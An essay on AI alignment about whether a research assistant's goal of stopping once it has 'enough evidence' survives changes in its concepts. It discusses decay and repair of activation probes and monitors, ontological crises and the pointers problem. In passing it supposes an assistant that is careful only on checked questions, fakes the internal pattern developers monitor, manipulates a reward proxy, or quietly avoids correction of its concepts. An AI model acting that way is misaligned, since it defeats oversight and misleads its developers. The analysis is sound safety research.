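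A more interesting limit is to update desires only when the feedback is trustworthy. Byrnes suggests that human compassion works partly like this. People learn what others' suffering is like from people who are physically present, and don't unlearn it when they think about absent people. That would help explain why most people would refuse to destroy a distant planet of happy aliens for a cup of bubble tea, even if nobody would find out.

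Developers could update the research assistant's standard for stopping only on questions whose answers someone later established independently. Suppose the reviewer is wrong on 100 of 10,000 questions, and independent answers exist for 500. Updating on the reviewer's judgments of all 10,000 gives the assistant 100 examples that reward predicting the reviewer's mistakes. Updating only on the 500 independent answers gives it none, as long as those answers are right. But questions with independent answers are likely to be unusual in other ways, and the assistant might learn to be careful only on questions that someone will check.

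Byrnes has since become less enthusiastic about pausing updates. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (2026), Byrnes admits that the earlier essay overstated the link between pausing and kindness. By itself, pausing produces things like phobias, which persist because nothing corrects them. In the alien example, it matters more that people's internal reward responds to whether they believe the aliens are happy. A comparable reward for the research assistant would depend on whether it believed the evidence was settled, not on what the reviewer could see. Developers would need a reliable way to read that belief, and the assistant might learn to produce the internal pattern they look for without having the evidence.

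Byrnes finds both options hard to accept, but now leans toward letting updates continue, as they do in people, and relying on the system's foresight to protect what it values. That seems reasonable only if its values are already fairly good.

Wentworth's proposal suggests a compromise. He expects developers would have to retarget the search regularly during training, because the search and the concepts are still forming. They could do the same with a limit, letting the assistant learn for a month, then finding its concept of enough again and reattaching the goal. An unwanted desire would then have only a month to grow, but the developers would have to solve the identification problem every time.

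## What happens to the goal when the concept changes

Suppose developers succeed, through training or by hand, in pointing the research assistant's goal at its concept of settled evidence. As the assistant's understanding improves, the improvement still has to reach whatever part of the system decides when to stop, and the new concept has to be recognizable as a version of the old one. Byrnes warns in *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* that if a system keeps learning after its desires stop updating, the earlier updates to those desires eventually lose their original meaning.

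### Reasoning, further training and successors

The assistant can improve its concept most quickly by reasoning during a task, which leaves its weights unchanged. Halfway through a question, it might notice that several newspapers have printed the same agency report, and write a note that these count as one source. Every later step can use that note, so if the decision to stop depends on the same judgment, the stopping point moves immediately. The lesson outlasts the conversation only if the assistant saves the note outside it. Reasoning can also change much more than one judgment. Byrnes thinks rigorous philosophical thought could overturn a system's basic categories even if nothing in the world had changed.

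The internal pattern that the goal depends on may also shift during a conversation. *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026) studied directions in a model's internal activity that correspond to concepts such as factuality. Claims represented as factual at the start of a conversation could be represented as non-factual by the end, or the reverse, though the representation of general information unrelated to the conversation mostly stayed the same. Such changes might be desirable, since a model that learns it was wrong should change what it represents as factual. But pushing the activity along the same direction also had very different effects at different points in the conversation, which suggests that the direction's role had changed. A goal that depended on a fixed direction might therefore be following a different concept by the hundredth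 document.

Further training makes this problem worse. Suppose the assistant's stopping mechanism is a fixed reader, which measures activity along one direction w, and that the strength of activity along w equals the judgment of enough, E. If training turns the concept's direction by an angle φ, the reader now measures

E × cos φ

At 60 degrees the signal is half as strong, so it never rises above 0.5, however good the evidence becomes. The assistant therefore never reaches its threshold and keeps reading. Another concept may also have moved into the old direction, in which case the assistant would stop for an unrelated reason.

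Probes show that representations do move like this. In *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026), probes matched to a model that was still training fell to near chance within 1,500 more steps. The information was often still there in another form. In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (2026), newly trained probes recovered most of the performance that frozen ones lost after fine-tuning. Fine-tuning aimed at privacy did the most damage to probes for private information. This is worrying because teaching an assistant about evidence might itself disconnect its goal from the concept. But safety fine-tuning left the probe for refusals fairly stable, so training related to a concept does not always disrupt the probe for it.

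These probes sat outside the network, so training did nothing to keep them working, whereas a goal is part of the network. If further training includes decisions about when to stop, misreading the concept lowers reward, and gradient descent corrects the error. The risk is greater when the model is trained on something else, such as predicting scientific papers, and nothing depends on the stopping mechanism.

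*Train the Model, Not the Reader* also describes a repair. The researchers ran the same inputs through the old and new versions of the model and fitted an affine map between their activity, which can rotate, stretch and shift it. This restored the probes in all nine cases without any labels. Rotation alone undid about half of the drift. A developer could reconnect a goal the same way, by translating new activity into the old format. But the map is fitted to reproduce the old version's activity, so if the developer fitted it on many questions with copied sources, it might also reproduce the old mistake about copies. The repair would then turn the pointer into a snapshot. Fitting the map on questions where the two versions agree about the evidence would be safer.

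A successor is a different system, so developers have to transfer the goal deliberately. If they write "read until the evidence settles the question" in its instructions, the successor interprets those words with its own, possibly better, concept. If they instead train it on 10,000 of the old assistant's decisions, and 300 of those treated copies as independent, those 300 examples teach it the same mistake. In both cases, they have to check again which goal the new system has learned.

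They could also try to reuse the probe itself on the successor model. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) found that probes can still work after a base model is fine-tuned on a stronger model's written reasoning. Such a successor is closely related to the original, though, and the paper stresses that a probe may detect no more than a classifier that sees only the words. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) tested probes that describe an internal state by its angular distance from a set of reference examples, so a rotation of the whole representation should affect them less. After fine-tuning on refusals, a version that combined six layers held up much better than standard probes. A more local version helped on a model with 3 billion parameters but did worse than standard probes on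 one with 7 billion.

### When the concept gets sharper

Learning that copied sources don't count separately makes the assistant's concept of "enough" more precise. The concept keeps its role, and the only change is how it applies to some cases.

Many real refinements are matters of degree. Suppose the assistant learns that newspapers in a certain region rely heavily on the same few informants, so each report after the first multiplies the odds by only 1.2 instead of 2. Ten reports now give odds of about 10 to 1, a probability of 0.91, compared with 0.999 under the old concept. The assistant would need 36 reports to reach its threshold. If its goal points at the current concept, it keeps reading or looks for better sources, without anyone having to decide what the goal now means. The optimistic argument works best for changes like this, as long as the goal stays connected to the concept.

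### When the concept splits

Early on, the assistant may have a single concept that covers both enough evidence to convince a careful reader and enough to be right. In its training cases, these always went together. As it learns more about people, it finds that evidence can meet one standard without meeting the other, because vivid testimony persuades readers more than it should and dry statistics persuade them less than they should. The assistant now has two concepts, but its goal referred to the single concept it had before.

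| What the assistant has found | Chance that a careful reader accepts the answer | Chance that the answer is right | If the goal now follows "convincing" | If the goal now follows "right" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three vivid eyewitness reports | 99.9% | 80% | Stops | Continues |
| One dry statistical table | 60% | 99.9% | Continues | Stops |

"Consults the current concept" doesn't settle which column applies, because there are two current concepts. The goal might also follow a mixture of them. If it used the average of the two chances, the assistant would continue in both cases, because an average can reach 99.9% only if each chance is at least 99.8%. The assistant would then look for persuasive material after the answer was already secure.

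A split in the concept therefore makes it unclear again what the goal points at. Training was supposed to settle that, but the split may happen after the rewards have stopped. The outcome could then depend on something as arbitrary as which new concept lies closer to the old direction in the network. Byrnes describes a similar difficulty with helpfulness. In his example, talking an unhappy religious fundamentalist out of their faith fits some connotations of the word very well and others badly.

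The assistant could resolve this by asking its developers whether they meant "right" or "convincing", and most would say "right". But it would ask only if it noticed that the two differ and treated the difference as a reason to ask. If its goal were already fixed to "convincing", it might see nothing to ask about.

### When new concepts replace the old one

A bigger change can leave the old concept unused in planning. The assistant might come to plan its reading entirely in terms of probabilities and the expected benefit of each further document, though it could still explain what people mean by "enough evidence".

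Byrnes suggests that a system whose goal loses its concept might form a new preference almost at random, or dislike every option and do nothing. It might also build new concepts that start with no value attached, and so become indifferent to what it used to care about. Indifference is dangerous when the goal is meant to set a limit, because if the assistant stops only when its old concept of "enough" becomes active, and that concept never becomes active again, its goal gives it no reason to stop.

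In *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)*, Byrnes argues that this could happen to the concept of manipulation. People usually think of someone's choices as coming from a free will that has no further cause. On this view, manipulating someone roughly means making their actions come from your will instead of theirs. But the better you can predict how a person's desires respond to what you say, the harder it is to find any choice that comes from them alone. A system that models people very well may then have little use for the distinction between manipulating and advising them.

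People manage to be helpful while using these confused concepts, and Byrnes considers whether an AI system could do the same. He notes that the moon seems to follow him when he walks at night, yet he could still calculate lunar trajectories for NASA. But he would use physics for the calculation and ignore his intuitive picture of the moon. If an AI system similarly planned with an accurate model of people, its aversion to "manipulation" would be tied to an intuitive concept that no longer guided its plans.

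The concept of "enough evidence" is probably less likely to be lost than the concept of manipulation, because it has an obvious replacement. An assistant that thinks about expected benefits can stop when another document wouldn't be worth the effort of reading it. The replacement isn't exact, though, because the assistant has to decide how much a right answer matters, and if it sets that value high enough, another document will almost always seem worth reading.

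### Values that depend on someone's model of the world

Developers face a version of this problem even if the assistant's concepts never change, because its concepts may not match theirs. John Wentworth calls this the pointers problem. In his simplified picture, a person chooses an action a to maximize

E[u(X) | do(a)]

where u measures how much the person values an outcome and X stands for the variables in their model of the world. Most of these are things the person infers, such as trees, cars and other people's happiness, and not the light that reaches their eyes. People also care about the things themselves and not just their own estimates. You might want a friend who disappeared ten years ago to be living happily, even if you will never find out.

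An AI system's model of the world has different variables from a person's. Wentworth asks which of the system's variables, if any, correspond to the things the person values. Sometimes none will, as when a person wants ghosts to be happy. The system could adopt the person's model, but it would then adopt the person's mistakes too. If it uses its own model, the things the person values may not appear in it.

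Relying on the person's estimates also causes problems. Wentworth imagines a system that learns what people want by showing them pictures of possible worlds. People rank a world lower when they see mass graves, so the system learns to prefer worlds where killings stay out of the news. Similarly, someone who asks the research assistant whether a medicine is safe wants the question to be settled, but can only report whether it seems settled.

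Wentworth thinks a general method could probably find most of the matches and report an error where no match exists. One commenter argued that no outside method should decide this, because people have preferences about how to carry their values over to a better picture of the world. Another suggested that a system should learn what concepts people have, then adjust those concepts in ways the people would endorse on reflection. When a concept splits, this seems clearly better than leaving the outcome to the geometry of a network.

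### A corridor that turns out to be longer

De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, studied what happens when a single agent changes its own model. An ontology is the set of states and things that a model uses to describe the world. For example, an agent that believes in classical physics might aim to keep a room at a certain temperature, which it defines by the movement of atoms. If it adopts quantum physics, in which atoms are no longer basic or clearly defined objects, it has to work out what its goal now means.

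De Blanc's method translates each state of the new model into states of the old one and then applies the old goal. If U is the old goal's score and φ is the translation, the new score of a state s is U(φ(s)). The translation can be uncertain, mapping one new state to a mixture of old ones. A second translation goes the other way, and an algorithm adjusts both until each model can simulate the other as accurately as possible.

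In the worked example, an agent believes it is in a corridor with four positions and wants to stand at the right-hand end. It can move left or right and can see only whether it is at either end. Then it learns that there are five positions. The best translation the algorithm found in ten runs looks like this:

| New position | Old position it corresponds to |
|---|---|
| 1 (left end) | 1 |
| 2 | 2 |
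| 3 | 2 or 3, with about equal probability |
| 4 | 3 |
| 5 (right end) | 4 |

The translation gives the new right-hand end a score of 1 and everything else 0, as most people would expect. If the agent had instead wanted to stand at position 2, the same translation would give new position 2 a score of 1 and new position 3 about 0.5, so a goal that used to be all or nothing could now be partly met.

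De Blanc calls the method ad hoc and says it would take too much computation for large models. Less obviously, in preserving a goal like "enough", the method can discard a refinement to the concept, just as a snapshot would. Suppose the assistant's old model recorded only how many documents it had read, while its new one also records how many are independent. The old model has just one state for ten documents, so the translation maps both "ten independent documents" and "ten documents, seven of them copies" to that state, and the old goal counts both as enough.

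A safeguard that protects a goal when new concepts replace the old one can also stop the goal from improving when the old concept only becomes more precise. A system would have to recognize which kind of change was happening, and many real changes will be a bit of both.

De Blanc also considers defining the goal by what the agent perceives, which stays the same whatever the agent believes about the world. An agent that maximizes its reward signal, for example, never has an ontological crisis. De Blanc rejects this approach because builders care about the world, and the signal is only a proxy that the agent may learn to manipulate. "The reviewer accepts the answer" is also a proxy that the assistant may learn to manipulate. It is the wrong goal, even though it would survive changes in the assistant's concepts much better than "the evidence settles the question".

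### Why words like "flourishing" seem to extend so well

Byrnes thinks an illusion partly explains why many people find it hard to believe that a capable system would misapply a familiar concept like human flourishing. Such words largely express approval. Similarly, whether someone says a cook "seasoned" a dish with salt or "contaminated" it with nutmeg mostly shows what the speaker thinks of the result.

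When you ask whether some strange future would count as human flourishing, you think about it from several angles, notice how you feel, and apply the word if the future seems good. You are using your own values to extend the word, so it always appears to extend correctly. A machine that learned the word from how people use it has no such reactions to consult, so Byrnes expects it to make mistakes that people would find surprisingly blatant.

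How people use the word "enough" depends partly on their reactions. Someone may call their own checking thorough but call the same checking dithering when a colleague does it. Byrnes's argument applies to how much doubt is acceptable, but much less to how likely an answer is to be wrong, because that likelihood doesn't depend on anyone's reactions.

One reply is that current models already judge unfamiliar cases rather well. A commenter on Byrnes's essay pointed out that Claude Opus can reason in detail about odd scenarios, using moral intuitions from its training, and argued that people also get much of their morality from culture and explicit reasoning. Another guessed that Claude 4 Opus's moral judgments would be closer than most people's to those Byrnes would reach after a day's thought. But after much longer reflection, that commenter gave about a 70% chance that most people would end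 up closer to Byrnes than Claude would.

Beren Millidge argues in *Alignment Likely Generalizes Further Than Capabilities* (2024) that a model learns human values largely as a by-product of learning to predict text, because people write about their values constantly. Millidge adds that judging whether an outcome is good is easier than bringing it about, just as checking a proof is easier than finding one. The reward model used in training is often only a small network, or even a single linear layer, on top of the main model's internal activity. This is good evidence that the main model already represents the relevant concepts. But a linear layer reads that activity in a fixed way, so it would need refitting after the main model changes.

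Millidge adds that a system unsure whether something is good can usually assume that it is bad. For a limit, the cautious assumption isn't obvious. An assistant that assumes it doesn't have enough evidence avoids answering too early, but it keeps reading. Stopping and reporting the doubt would usually be better.

Byrnes replies that the strange cases people try on language models aren't really new to the models, because the internet is full of science fiction and people's reactions to it. He says a truly new case would be more like showing today's world to an ancient Egyptian. He accepts that current language models are basically fine, mainly because they learn by imitating people, but he expects imitation to matter less in future systems. The commenter who defended Claude's intuitions answers that people may be no better at judging new cases, since an ancient Egyptian would probably disapprove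 of our not worshipping Ra.

Both sides have a point, and the answer may differ for the two parts of "enough". A model trained only on text from 1990 would have read nothing about websites that automatically rewrite one another's articles. It could still work out that the rewritten articles don't count separately, because the principle about copies covers them. It would have less to go on if asked how much doubt people should accept from a machine that answers millions of questions a day.

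Carlsmith offers a different reassurance in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*. Even if today's models behave well because of a mix of strange, unhuman drives, a similar mix might make more powerful systems behave at least as well. The assistant's concept of "enough" would then not need to work like a person's, as long as it gave acceptable answers. *Some reasons alignment doesn't generalise well* agrees with Millidge that misunderstanding isn't the main obstacle, but is pessimistic about the goals a system will have.

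### Would a system protect its present concept?

Byrnes thinks it is a very strong default, but not a certainty, that systems that care about the distant future will resist changes to their desires. People resist brainwashing, yet many are glad their desires have changed as they got older.

An assistant with a snapshot goal can study the reliability of sources as much as it likes without threatening that goal, because its stopping rule doesn't depend on what it learns. It would have a reason to object only if developers tried to replace the snapshot. If the assistant's goal points at the concept instead, learning about evidence changes what it aims at. Whether it welcomes this depends on how it judges the change.

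If a system wants enough evidence, whatever that turns out to be, it will see a more accurate concept of "enough" as useful information. But it might instead judge the change by its present concept. Suppose it wants to settle as many questions as possible by the end of the year. It has settled 100 by its present concept, and a better concept would reopen 40 of them. By its present concept, those 40 are already settled, so adopting the better one would waste time.

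A commenter on Byrnes's earlier plan raised this problem using the moon and the paper circle. Someone who already thinks the paper circle is the moon will judge any correction by that belief, and so will defend the paper. By their present standard, accepting the correction looks worse because a distant rock is much harder to protect than a piece of paper.

The assistant could avoid a correction by skipping articles about unreliable sources, without tampering with its own weights. Skipping them would look like ordinary decisions about what to read.

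Some resistance to changes in the concept would be useful, because if the goal follows the concept, anyone who can change the concept can change the goal. An essay that persuaded the assistant that no evidence is ever enough could make it use its whole budget, while one that persuaded it that official statements always settle the matter could make it stop after a single press release. Neither essay would affect a snapshot goal. Developers could ask the assistant to accept a new standard only after that standard had done better than the old one at predicting which answers turned out to be right.

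In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, Byrnes describes a general dilemma about whether developers should lock in some of a system's values, such as that torture is bad. Locking them in rules out moral progress and makes the system brittle, but otherwise developers can't predict what the system will want after large changes in technology and understanding.

For a limit on evidence, developers may not have to either fix the whole concept of "enough" or leave all of it open to revision. They could let the assistant revise how strongly each source supports an answer, which it can check against the world, and decide for themselves how much doubt is acceptable. If they fixed the required confidence at 0.999, the assistant would still read too much on trivial questions and perhaps too little on serious ones, but people could see the number and change it.
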